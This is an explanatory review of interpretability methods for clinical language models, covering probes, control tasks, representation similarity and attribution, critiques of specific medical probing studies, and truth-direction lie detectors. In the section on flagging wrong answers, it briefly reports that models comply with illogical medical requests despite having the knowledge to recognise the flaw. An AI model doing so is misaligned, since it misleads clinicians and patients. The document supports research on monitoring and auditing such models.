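# Interpreting clinical language models: probing, representation similarity and attribution

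## Clinical language models and what an interpretability method can claim

A clinical language model is a pre-trained language model used for clinical text or medical questions, whether or not it was trained on medical data. Interpretability research on these models tries to find out what information they carry internally and what their predictions depend on. Neither can be determined from accuracy on a test set, because a model that predicts death from hospital notes can get the same score by responding to signs of organ failure or to a phrase that one ward's doctors tend to type when they expect a patient to die.

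Clinical language models have five main uses. Note classification sorts documents, such as pathology reports by tumour grade. Diagnosis coding assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use to record and bill diagnoses. Mortality prediction estimates a patient's risk of dying within a set period, such as the 30 days used in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026). Triage ranks patients by how urgently they need care. Question answering covers exam questions as well as questions from doctors and patients, and it draws a large share of the research. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, a scoping review of 157 health-care studies of models that look up documents before answering, found question answering in 89 of them.

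### From a sentence to a prediction

"Mr. ___ has hypertension and received naloxone overnight" is an invented line from a discharge summary, the document a hospital writes when a patient leaves. The underscores replace a name, and naloxone is a drug that reverses opioid overdoses.

The model first cuts the line into tokens, pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the encoder from which many medical encoders descend. Its vocabulary of 30,000 tokens includes neither medical word in the example, so it splits "hypertension" into "hyper" and "tension", and "naloxone" into "na", "lo", "xon" and "e". Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020) showed these splits in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, where they compared BERT with their own encoder, PubMedBERT. PubMedBERT has a biomedical vocabulary and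 keeps both words whole. A method that scores tokens therefore gives "naloxone" four scores in BERT and one in PubMedBERT, and whoever uses the method has to decide how to combine the four.

Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT, to which the model adds a vector for the token's position in the text. Twelve layers follow. Within a layer, an attention step adds to each token's vector a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, with weights that the model computes from the vectors themselves. A feed-forward step then transforms each token's vector separately and adds the result. If one leaves out a rescaling step, the update in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) comes to

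h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the hidden state, the vector the model holds for a token at layer ℓ. A note of 400 tokens therefore yields 4,800 hidden states in a twelve-layer model. Nearly every method in this field starts with a choice of which of them to examine.

Different types of model turn hidden states into predictions in different ways. BERT is an encoder, which turns a whole text into vectors. Each token's vector can depend on every other token in the text, whether before or after it. BERT also places a classification marker before the first word. To predict 30-day mortality, a final layer multiplies the marker's last hidden state by a table of weights with one row per label, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one.

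Llama, Qwen and Gemma are decoders, which generate text token by token. They stack layers as encoders do, but each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In the example, an encoder's hidden states for "hypertension" can carry information about naloxone, but a decoder's cannot because naloxone comes later. Only the last position has access to the full input. The model uses that position's final hidden state to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, then picks one, appends it and repeats. To get a diagnosis from a decoder, a researcher might label the options with letters and compare the letters' probabilities. Decoders also tend to be larger than encoders. The Llama-type model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

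A decoder's last position has access to the whole note, which makes it a natural place to examine. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) instead averages over all the note's tokens, on the grounds that the final hidden state encodes the next token rather than a summary of the note. Both choices are defensible, but they measure slightly different things, so a result from one may not hold for the other.

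Models also differ in how much text they accept. Many encoders accept at most 512 tokens, and clinical documents often run longer. In *BioClinical ModernBERT*, Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025) raised the limit to 8,192 for a clinical encoder. *Customizing Open Source LLMs for Quantitative Medication Attribute Extraction* (2025) reports a limit of 128,000 for the decoder Gemma 3 and its medical variant MedGemma. If a hospital's software cuts a summary at token 512, no method can trace the prediction to a sentence after the cut.

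### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from unlabelled text. For BERT, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to recover the originals from the context on both sides. The training text was about 3.3 billion words from Wikipedia and a collection of books. A decoder is instead trained to predict the next token.

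Medical encoders differ mainly in the text they were trained on after, or instead of, Wikipedia. *Diagnosing Transformers* (Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2023) describes how the models are related. BioBERT is BERT with further pre-training on abstracts from PubMed, the index of biomedical papers. Clinical BioBERT is BioBERT with further pre-training on hospital notes. PubMedBERT was trained from scratch on PubMed abstracts only.

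Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples of one task. It usually adds one output layer and adjusts all of the model's parameters, so the hidden states change too. Training a probe can look similar, but it leaves the model unchanged. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's frozen hidden states to predict some property. A finding about a pre-trained model therefore may not hold for the fine-tuned version that a hospital runs.

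### The notes and the exam questions

Most public research on clinical notes relies on MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, which holds de-identified records from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its current note collection, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), contains 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients and about 2.3 million radiology reports. Three underscores replace each name or other identifier.

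Moving beyond this single source is hard. Sounack and colleagues assembled 20 clinical datasets from several countries because earlier encoders relied on one institution, but by their own token counts, the two MIMIC collections make up about 98% of the clinical text. Clinical BioBERT was pre-trained on notes from MIMIC-III, the older collection, so studies that examine it on those notes are using its own training text. How it behaves on another hospital's notes is an open question.

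A MIMIC discharge summary has a fairly regular layout. *The Word and the Way* (2026) lists the chief complaint, history of the present illness, past medical history, hospital course, physical exams and discharge diagnoses. The discharge diagnoses are a problem for studies of diagnosis because, if the summary names the disease, a probe can recover the diagnosis from hidden states that encode little more than the presence of a term.

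The labels are also imperfect. A trained medical coder reads the record and assigns the ICD codes, so researchers get expert judgements without having to annotate the notes themselves. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that coders also copy codes from earlier visits or add them for billing. The team kept only each note's primary code and grouped the codes into 17 broad disease chapters, such as circulatory or respiratory disease, which removes some of the noise but loses detail.

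Studies of question answering mostly rely on two exam collections. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) presents MedQA, a set of medical board exam questions with 12,723 in English and larger sets in simplified and traditional Chinese. A typical item describes a 65-year-old man with hypertension, lists his drugs, pulse and blood pressure, mentions a heart murmur, and asks for the most likely cause. *MedMCQA* (2022) has about 194,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, across 21 subjects. Unlike ward notes, these questions are short and clean and have one correct answer, so a finding on exam questions is weak evidence about notes.

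### AUROC and F1

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is one of two scores that recur throughout the literature. Suppose a model gives a risk score to each of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom die within 30 days. AUROC is the probability that a random patient who died has a higher score than a random survivor, with ties counting half. Here, that is the share of the 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs that the model ranks correctly. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

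F1 needs a decision, not just a ranking. Say the hospital flags the 100 patients with the highest risk and 30 of them die. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 30/100 or 0.30. Recall, the share of deaths that the flags catch, is 30/50 or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.30 × 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.40

Plain accuracy would mislead here. The flags give 91% accuracy, while a model that predicts survival for everyone gets 95% but identifies none of the patients who die, so its recall is zero and, by convention, so is its F1. AUROC can also mislead, because it does not depend on how rare the outcome is, and a high value can accompany many false alarms. F1 depends on the cut-off. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* picks the cut-off that maximises F1 on a separate validation set, which is a sensible choice. With several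 classes, macro-F1 averages the F1 of each class, so a rare tumour grade counts as much as a common one.

### Four claims

If a hospital fine-tuned an encoder to predict 30-day mortality and ran it on the naloxone sentence, a researcher might make four quite different claims about the encoder.

One claim is that opioid overdose can be decoded from the model's hidden states. To test this, a researcher collects hidden states from many notes, labels each note for overdose, trains a probe and tests it on new patients. The probe has to score better than controls, because a probe can learn a good deal by itself. Even then, the finding is a correlation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places it on the lowest rung of computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder: association, intervention, and the counterfactual question of what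 would have happened in a particular case. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. A probe can succeed even if the model never uses overdose when it predicts death.

Similarity methods support claims about two models, or about one model before and after fine-tuning. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every pair of notes in each model and correlates the two sets of distances. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two models' hidden states in a related way. High similarity means that the same notes tend to be close together or far apart in both models. It does not show which properties the models encode or whether their predictions agree.

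Another possible claim is that the prediction depends on certain words. Attribution gives each input word a score for its contribution. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes two broad approaches. One deletes a token and records the change in the output. If the predicted risk falls from 0.30 to 0.18 without "naloxone", the word's score is 0.12. The other computes a gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the token's vector changes slightly. In both cases, the score is specific to one note and may not hold for another. Checking whether a given set of scores reflects the model's computation requires a separate faithfulness test.

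The last claim is that the model uses a piece of information internally. Deleting words cannot establish this. Removing "naloxone" changes every computation that depends on the word, and the predicted risk might fall because the model used the word as a sign of overdose or as a sign of any emergency treatment. The researcher has to change the hidden states, for example by removing the direction that a probe associates with overdose, by steering (adding such a direction while the model runs), or by activation patching, which swaps in a hidden state from a run on another note. If this changes the predicted risk more than an arbitrary edit of the same size does, the information contributes to the prediction. Joshi and colleagues caution that the edit may be sufficient to change the output without being necessary, since other pathways in the model could have the same effect.

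| Claim | Method | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A property is decodable from hidden states | Probe | A score on new patients that beats the controls |
| Two models' hidden states are similar | RSA or CKA | The same texts in both models, and a score above that of an untrained model |
| A prediction depends on certain words | Attribution | A matching change in the output when those words change |
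| The model uses a piece of information internally | Patching, steering or removal of a direction | A change in the output larger than arbitrary edits cause |

Researchers often blur these distinctions. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method had shown. They ranked the claims by their verbs and treated "encodes" as a strong one, so the figure measures loose wording at least as much as wrong conclusions. Loose wording is itself a problem in medicine, because a clinician who reads that a model "represents" sepsis will reasonably assume that sepsis affects its output.

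### What access allows

The claims a researcher can test depend on their access to the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so a researcher can run the model locally, save every hidden state, compute gradients and edit the computation midway. BERT and its medical variants, Llama, Qwen and Gemma all allow this. Most commercial interfaces return only text and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens. With those probabilities, a researcher can delete words from the input and measure how the answer changes, but nobody outside the company can train a probe, compute representation similarity or run a patching experiment.

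Medical studies of language models have relied heavily on closed models. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field*, a scoping review of 142 studies, counted 218 uses of a model, of which 114 were GPT-3.5 and 65 were GPT-4. Both models are now old, and the review did not set out to cover interpretability, but many clinical test results therefore concern models whose hidden states nobody outside OpenAI can examine. Researchers can study an open model instead, but they can only guess whether its internals resemble those of the closed one.

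Privacy rules, like the technical limits, are a reason to run models locally. Access to MIMIC notes requires training and a signed agreement, and PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) states that the agreement forbids sharing the data with third parties, including through APIs. PhysioNet, which distributes MIMIC, strongly recommends local models. It asks anyone who uses a cloud service to verify that the provider does not keep the data, train models on it or let people review it.

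Researchers can therefore study a closed model mostly by asking it questions. Some authors call a battery of medical questions "knowledge probing", but this involves no probe in the sense above, because nobody trains a classifier or examines hidden states. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) tests medical knowledge by asking the model questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and other sources, although its title suggests a study of hidden states. A model may answer a question about naloxone incorrectly even when a probe recovers the right answer from its hidden states. A correct answer, in turn, does not reveal which internal information produced it.

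## Training a probe on hidden states and controlling for what it learns by itself

The most common claim about the internals of a clinical language model is that its hidden states encode some property. The usual evidence is a probe, an ordinary classifier, often logistic regression, trained to predict the property from those states. It is hard to tell how much of the probe's score comes from the model and how much from what the probe itself learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if hidden states preserve the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

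### The procedure

To test whether a decoder's hidden states reveal that a patient had an opioid overdose, a researcher first needs labels, which are easy to get from ICD codes. The researcher should also cut the list of discharge diagnoses from the notes, so that the probe has to rely on less direct signs than the word "overdose", such as naloxone. The same method works with other labels. For example, probes that flag wrong medical answers use labels for whether the model's own answer to a question is correct.

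The next step is to split the data by patient, so that all of a patient's notes go into the same training, validation or test set. MIMIC-IV-Note has about 2.3 discharge summaries per patient, and doctors often copy text from one admission to the next. If a patient's notes are in more than one set, a probe can score well by recognising the patient.

The researcher then chooses a token position (or an average over all tokens) and a layer. A 32-layer decoder has 33 candidate layers, counting the input vectors. Researchers usually train a probe on each layer and keep the layer whose probe does best on the validation patients. Using the test patients to choose the layer would inflate the result, because the best of 33 noisy scores is partly due to luck.

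A two-class linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 parameters, so with 1,000 training notes it can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Penalising large weights (regularisation) limits this overfitting. The researcher then runs the chosen probe once on the test patients and reports AUROC or accuracy. The confidence interval should come from resampling patients, since notes about the same person are not independent.

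### Two linear probes

A logistic probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state h and turns it into a probability:

p(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

The weights w and the offset b are the values that minimise

−Σ [y log p(h) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(h))] + λ‖w‖²

where y is 1 for overdose notes and 0 for the others, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With more than two classes, each class has its own weights and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

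A difference-of-means probe needs no such optimisation. It averages the hidden states of each class and subtracts:

w = mean h of overdose notes − mean h of other notes

A new note's score is w·h. Suppose, as an invented example, that hidden states have only two numbers, and that the overdose notes average (3, 1) and the others (1, 1). Then w is (2, 0), and the point halfway between the averages scores 4. A note at (2.5, 4) scores 5, which is above 4, so the probe labels it an overdose.

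Logistic regression usually predicts better than the difference of means because it can discount noisy or redundant coordinates. For the same reason, it may put large weights on small quirks of the training notes. The difference of means is the direction from one class's average hidden state to the other's, and researchers often use it when they plan to steer the model afterwards.

Both probes assume linearity, meaning that moving along one direction makes the property steadily more likely and a flat boundary separates the classes. A model could store information in other ways. For instance, a patient's age might lie along a curve, and a linear probe could then miss much of it. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent from the hidden states. A multilayer perceptron, which is a probe with its own hidden layer, can draw curved boundaries, but it can also learn much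 more by itself.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels across the training notes and refit the probe. The refitted probe's AUROC on new patients should be about 0.5. If it isn't, the researcher has probably let the test labels influence some choice, such as the layer. Shuffling also shows the chance level for accuracy, which can be far above 50% when one class is common. Results vary from one shuffle to the next, so *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeats the shuffle ten times and averages the results. For numerical targets, the same paper reports the share of the control's error that the probe removes, 1 − (probe error / control error), a measure that would suit laboratory values or length of stay.

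A shuffled-label test is easy to pass because the probe only needs to find some real regularity in the text. Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure how much a probe can memorise, so they built control tasks with a pattern that is arbitrary but learnable. In their main experiment, probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. In the control version, every distinct word receives a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "naloxone" might always be tagged as a preposition. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

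| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes tag words about equally well, but the 1,000-unit probe also gets 92.8% of an arbitrary mapping right, so its 97.3% tagging accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise such probes, mostly did not help.

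Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to access in the first layer, which helps a probe that works by memorising. Choosing a layer by accuracy alone may therefore favour the one where word identity is easiest to access.

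Selectivity works better for comparing probes on the same hidden states than as an absolute measure of what a model encodes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier. This method reached 74.48% accuracy on a random-tag task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for control accuracy. But the random tag depends on the word, and hidden states encode which word they belong to, so part of the control accuracy comes from the model.

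Clinical notes need a different control task, because the label usually belongs to a whole note. Giving each patient a random label would not work, because no probe could predict the labels of new patients, so the random labels have to be tied to something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers a good template. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success is more common at early positions in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. Against this second control, selectivity in AUROC was positive for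 all 50 probes at the main layers, with means of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

When notes come from several hospitals, the control can use the hospital instead of the position. If 30% of one hospital's notes involve overdose and 5% of another's do, a probe can reach a respectable AUROC by recognising the hospital's template. If the labels were shuffled within each hospital, the probe would score nearly the same, which would reveal the shortcut.

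### Untrained models, word counts and description length

A randomly initialised model has the same architecture as the model under study but untrained weights. It still gives each token its own vector and mixes the vectors across the text, so a probe can recover a good deal from it. If a probe does no better on the pre-trained model, pre-training has contributed nothing the probe can detect. An analysis of prostate pathology reports used a randomly initialised BERT as this kind of control.

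A bag-of-words baseline uses no language model. It counts the words in each note, usually gives less weight to words that appear in many notes (a scheme called TF-IDF), and trains a logistic classifier on the counts, which takes very little compute. It shows which labels can be predicted from vocabulary alone. This is probably the most important control for clinical notes, since doctors tend to use specific terms for specific conditions.

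Minimum-description-length probing addresses a different weakness. Accuracy does not reflect how much training the probe needed, and two sets of hidden states can lead to the same final score when one needs 50 examples and the other 5,000. The method instead measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The sender transmits a first block of labels at full price, which is one bit each for two classes. Both sides train a probe on that block and use its probabilities to encode the next one, then retrain on everything so far, and so on:

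total bits = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(y | h)

Here n₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of classes, and the sum runs over all later notes. The probability for each note comes from a probe trained only on earlier blocks. A correct label adds 0.15 bits to the code length if the probe gave it a probability of 0.9, and 3.3 bits if the probe gave it 0.1. Information that is easy to extract gives a short code because the probe becomes accurate early. Hewitt and Liang found a related effect when they reduced the training data. Probes needed fewer examples to learn real part-of-speech tags than random ones. The code length still needs a baseline, such as the length for a control task or for word counts.

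### A worked example

In this invented example, a researcher tests an overdose probe on 1,000 new patients, half of whom had an overdose. The probe's accuracy is 0.82, where chance is 0.50. For the control task, the researcher gives each chief complaint a random label, shared by all patients with that complaint, and the probe reaches 0.70. A bag-of-words classifier reaches 0.80 on the real labels.

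Selectivity is 0.82 − 0.70 = 0.12. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property. Here, though, the researcher has shown little beyond the fact that overdose notes use different words, because the probe beats the word-count baseline by only 0.02, or 20 patients. If the probe alone is right on 80 patients and the word classifier alone on 60, McNemar's test, which compares these two counts, gives a p-value of about 0.09.

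This does not prove that the model encodes only vocabulary. In ordinary notes, words and meaning agree so often that a probe would score almost the same whichever it relied on. Better evidence would come from notes whose words are misleading, such as one in which the patient's brother died of an overdose, or one in which naloxone had no effect and the team found a stroke. If the probe handled those cases and the word classifier did not, the probe would have to be using information beyond vocabulary.

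### An early test on patient names

In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) asked whether a hospital could safely release a model trained on notes that still contained names. They inserted invented names into MIMIC-III notes, trained BERT on the result, and tried to recover the conditions of 27,906 patients. When they gave the model a name and had it fill in the condition, it ranked ICD codes with an AUROC of 0.614. That is above chance, but ranking the codes by how common they were, without using any information about the patient, gave 0.926. They also trained a small multilayer perceptron on the classification token's hidden state for sentences that paired a name with a condition, and compared it with a version that omitted the name. They concluded that simple probing could not meaningfully extract patient information, but warned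 that stronger attacks might. Only 0.3% of sentences in these notes contained a surname, so the result may not hold for a hospital whose doctors use names more often.

### Evidence strength in 22 models

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, used many of these controls to test whether hidden states reveal how well supported a medical claim is, which matters to doctors who read a model's summaries. The experiments ran in June 2026 on 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Twelve were general models, six were medical, and four had extra training in step-by-step reasoning.

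The corpus contains 45,134 short claims from six public sources. Of these, 20,611 from four of the sources are graded high, moderate, low or very low.

| Source | Graded claims | Basis of the grade | Grades present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer, a database of randomised trials | 19,870 | Rank on an automated risk-of-bias score | Moderate, low, very low |
| Medical reversals, practices that a trial overturned | 395 | Apparent strength before the reversal | High |
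| Community Preventive Services Task Force | 224 | Strength of the panel's finding | High, moderate, low |
| US Preventive Services Task Force | 122 | Letter grade | All four |

Tayebi Arasteh trained a regularised logistic probe at every layer on the hidden state of each claim's final token, chose the layer using validation claims, and tested on 3,093 others. Across models, the median AUROC was 71.8 on a scale of 0 to 100, ranging from 69.5 to 75.7. With shuffled labels, it was 44.8. Larger models did not do better. Within the Qwen3 family, the score fell from 75.7 at 0.6 billion parameters to 70.4 at 14 billion, then rose to 72.5 at 32 billion. Medical training had no reliable effect, and the reasoning models were the weakest group.

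A TF-IDF word classifier on the same claims scored 78.9, higher than any of the 22 probes, which weakens the case from these results that every model keeps some internal estimate of evidence strength. Adding the hidden states to the word classifier's score lowered performance by 5.6 points on average. Tayebi Arasteh also tested how well each method ordered pairs of claims with different grades. The word classifier won by more than 8 points, whether or not the two claims had similar wording. Tayebi Arasteh calls the signal "largely lexical", which seems right.

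A more serious problem is that a claim's grade nearly coincides with its source. Trialstreamer supplies 96% of the graded claims but none of those graded high, while reversals supply 77% of those graded high. Reversals are also easy to spot. Their median length is 130 words, against 22 for Trialstreamer, and the example the paper prints in full reports the trial that overturned the practice and then states that this "is a reversal". A probe can therefore identify such claims by their length or wording, without detecting anything about the strength of the evidence. The headline AUROC averages four scores, one per grade, so the small high group has a quarter of the weight. If the probe separated that group perfectly, the other three scores would average only about 62.

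Tayebi Arasteh tried several ways to control for differences between sources. Fitting the probe within a single source, where style is roughly constant, lowered the median AUROC to 59.9, which is above chance but a much smaller effect. Another test used the three grading frameworks (Trialstreamer and the two task forces), training on two and testing on the third. The US Preventive Services Task Force is the most useful test set because it covers all four grades in one style, but it has only 122 claims, seven of them in the low group. Across frameworks the score was 52.0, slightly below the 53.1 from permuted labels. Trying to remove the directions that identify the source and then retesting transfer produced no stable estimate.

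Transfer across medical topics had a higher median, 58.0, but scores for single topics ranged from 38.7 for excessive alcohol use to 100.0 for cardiovascular disease. The paper explains that the claims in high-scoring topics came from a single source, which the probe was detecting.

A further analysis found that the directions for grade and factual truth are nearly perpendicular, which the paper takes as a sign that models separate the two. I put less weight on this result than the paper does, because in the balanced set used for that test, almost all the low-grade claims with truth labels come from a single collection of trial outcomes, while the high-grade ones come from elsewhere. The probe decoded grade at 99.9 on this set, which looks more like detecting the source than assessing the evidence.

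### Decodable but not stated

Tayebi Arasteh also asked the 22 models directly to choose one of the four grades for every test claim, and 16 gave usable answers. Their median accuracy was 22.2%, or 21.8% when the prompt included eight graded examples. Random guessing gives 25%, and the probes reached about 47%. The paper concludes that models contain a signal of evidence strength that does not appear in their answers.

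Accuracy exaggerates this gap. Nearly half the test claims are graded "low", so always answering "low" would score 48.5%, above the median probe. The probe could learn that "low" is common from its 14,425 training claims, but the prompted models were not given this information. Rank correlation with the true grade is less sensitive to this difference, and the probe still scores higher, at 0.342 against −0.034 for the stated grades (0.075 with examples).

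It is less clear what the models failed to state, because for most of these claims "moderate" means that the trial fell in the top quarter of this corpus on an automated score. A probe learns that scale from its labels, but a model that rates evidence in the ordinary medical sense would not be expected to reproduce it from a single sentence. Steering six models along the grade direction changed their stated certainty no more reliably than steering along random directions.

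*MedProb* (Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios, September 2026) claims that medical models encode far more knowledge than their answers show. The paper covers vision-language models, which take an image along with text, and uses closed questions about scans and tissue slides. A logistic probe on the hidden state of the last input token predicts the answer option. For Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, average accuracy over three datasets was 65.9% with a prompt and 81.6% with a probe. The difference was largest on PATH-VQA, a set of yes/no pathology questions, where accuracy was 59.8% with a prompt and 86.2% with a probe.

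Part of the gap comes from the answer format. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues skipped text generation and picked the option the model gave the highest probability, accuracy across nine combinations of model and dataset rose from 59.8% to 64.4%. The probe reached 78.6%, and they attribute the remaining 14 points to richer access to the model's internal information. But the probe had trained on up to 1,000 labelled questions from the same dataset, while the prompt had no examples, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of internal access from the effect of training.

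A probe can learn things from its labels that have little to do with medicine, such as which kinds of question usually have the answer "yes". MedProb helps to measure this with a control probe that is trained and tested with a blank image in place of the scan.

| Model and dataset | Prompt, real image (%) | Probe, blank image (%) | Probe, real image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, SLAKE | 69.9 | 67.2 | 82.4 |
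| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, VQA-RAD | 68.1 | 68.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, SLAKE | 76.6 | 67.7 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VQA-RAD | 69.6 | 68.4 | 75.3 |

In three of the four rows, a probe given a blank image scored within three points of a prompted model given the real scan. Using the real image raised the probe's score by 7 to 16 points, so the hidden states contain usable visual information. The paper reports no blank-image result for PATH-VQA, where the gap between the probe and the prompted model is widest.

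A fairer comparison also trains the generating model on the labels. Nourbakhsh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on each full training set, then trained probes on the fine-tuned models' hidden states using at most 1,000 of the same examples. The probes still scored higher on SLAKE (84.7% against 79.5%) and VQA-RAD (70.3% against 59.5%), but the fine-tuned models matched them on PATH-VQA. PATH-VQA had shown the largest gap before fine-tuning, which suggests that most of that gap came from the probes' access to labels. The SLAKE and VQA-RAD results are the paper's best evidence for information that is present in a model's hidden states but missing from its answers, though they come from only two models, and the VQA-RAD test set has only 263 questions.

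MedProb also compares 14 general models with their medical versions and finds no consistent benefit from medical training. That agrees with the evidence-strength study, but MedProb's detailed results are inconsistent. A table puts the medical model MediX-R1-2B 11 points ahead of its general counterpart, while the appendix's layer-by-layer results put it well behind.

If hidden states contained a general signal for the correct medical answer, a probe trained on one dataset should work on another. For the small model InternVL3-1B, a probe trained on PATH-VQA scored 82.2% on that dataset but 57.4% on SLAKE, where prompting the model scored 75.7%. For this model and Qwen3-VL-2B, no probe trained on a different dataset beat prompting by more than 2 points on any of the three benchmarks. Probes trained on other datasets beat prompting by up to 6 points for LLaVA-V0-7B, the weakest model in this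 test, but its prompted accuracy was close to chance. Using a probe to recover correct answers missing from a model's output will therefore probably require labelled cases from the setting where the probe will run.

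## Using probes to flag wrong medical answers

The MedProb probes chose an answer themselves. A more modest proposal is to let the language model answer and use a probe to estimate whether each answer is correct, so that a doctor can review the doubtful ones. This could help because models sometimes give false answers that they have the information to reject. *When helpfulness backfires* (2025) found that language models do not reliably resist illogical medical requests, even when they have the knowledge to recognise the flaw.

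To build such a probe, a researcher pairs each question with a correct and a wrong answer, then trains a linear probe on a decoder's hidden state near the end of the text to tell the two answers apart. Checking a new answer then takes one run of the model. The probe works beyond its training questions only if the hidden states of correct and wrong answers differ in roughly the same way across subjects and wordings. Researchers call this common difference, if it exists, a truth direction.

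### The dispute over a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argued that larger models represent whether a statement is true along a direction in their hidden states. They gave LLaMA-2 models simple statements, such as which country a city is in, and found that the hidden states for true and false statements separated along a line. Probes trained on one topic often worked on others, and changing the hidden states along the probe's direction made the model treat false statements as true and vice versa. The probes detected more than how likely the text was, since among negated statements about cities, the 70-billion-parameter model tended to assign lower probability to the true ones (a correlation of −0.63).

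Negation also exposed a weakness. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separated true from false statements was roughly perpendicular to the direction that separated true from false negated statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that truth can be confounded with another property, such as how closely a city and a country are associated.

An invented example shows how this could mislead a probe. Suppose hidden states have two numbers, one for truth and a larger one for association. "Paris is in France" is (1, 2) and "Paris is in Japan" is (−1, −2). A difference-of-means probe trained on these two statements has weights (2, 4). "Paris is not in Japan" is true, but Paris and Japan are weakly associated, so its hidden state is (1, −2). Its score is 2 − 8 = −6, and the probe classifies it as false. The probe also classifies "Paris is not in France" as true, because its hidden state is (−1, 2) and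 its score is 6. If the training data include all four statements, the association cancels out, the weights become (2, 0), and the probe classifies every statement correctly.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed a similar remedy in *Truth is Universal*. They found a two-dimensional subspace in which true statements separate from false ones, whether affirmative or negated, and trained a lie detector that models truth separately from polarity (whether a statement is negated). They found the same structure in Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral models.

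Sceptics think probes mostly learn features that happen to accompany truth in the training data. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2024) showed that earlier probes failed on statements containing "not". *LLM Knowledge Is Brittle* (Haller and colleagues, 2025) reported that small changes in wording made probes fail. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad and colleagues, 2025) found that probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills.

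### A medical test that changes one thing at a time

Tests that move a probe from one dataset to another are hard to interpret because style, subject and the source of the wrong answers all change together. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tried to separate these factors. They took 500 MedQA questions and paired each one once with its correct answer and once with a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four styles, producing 4,000 texts: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical shorthand and casual internet writing.

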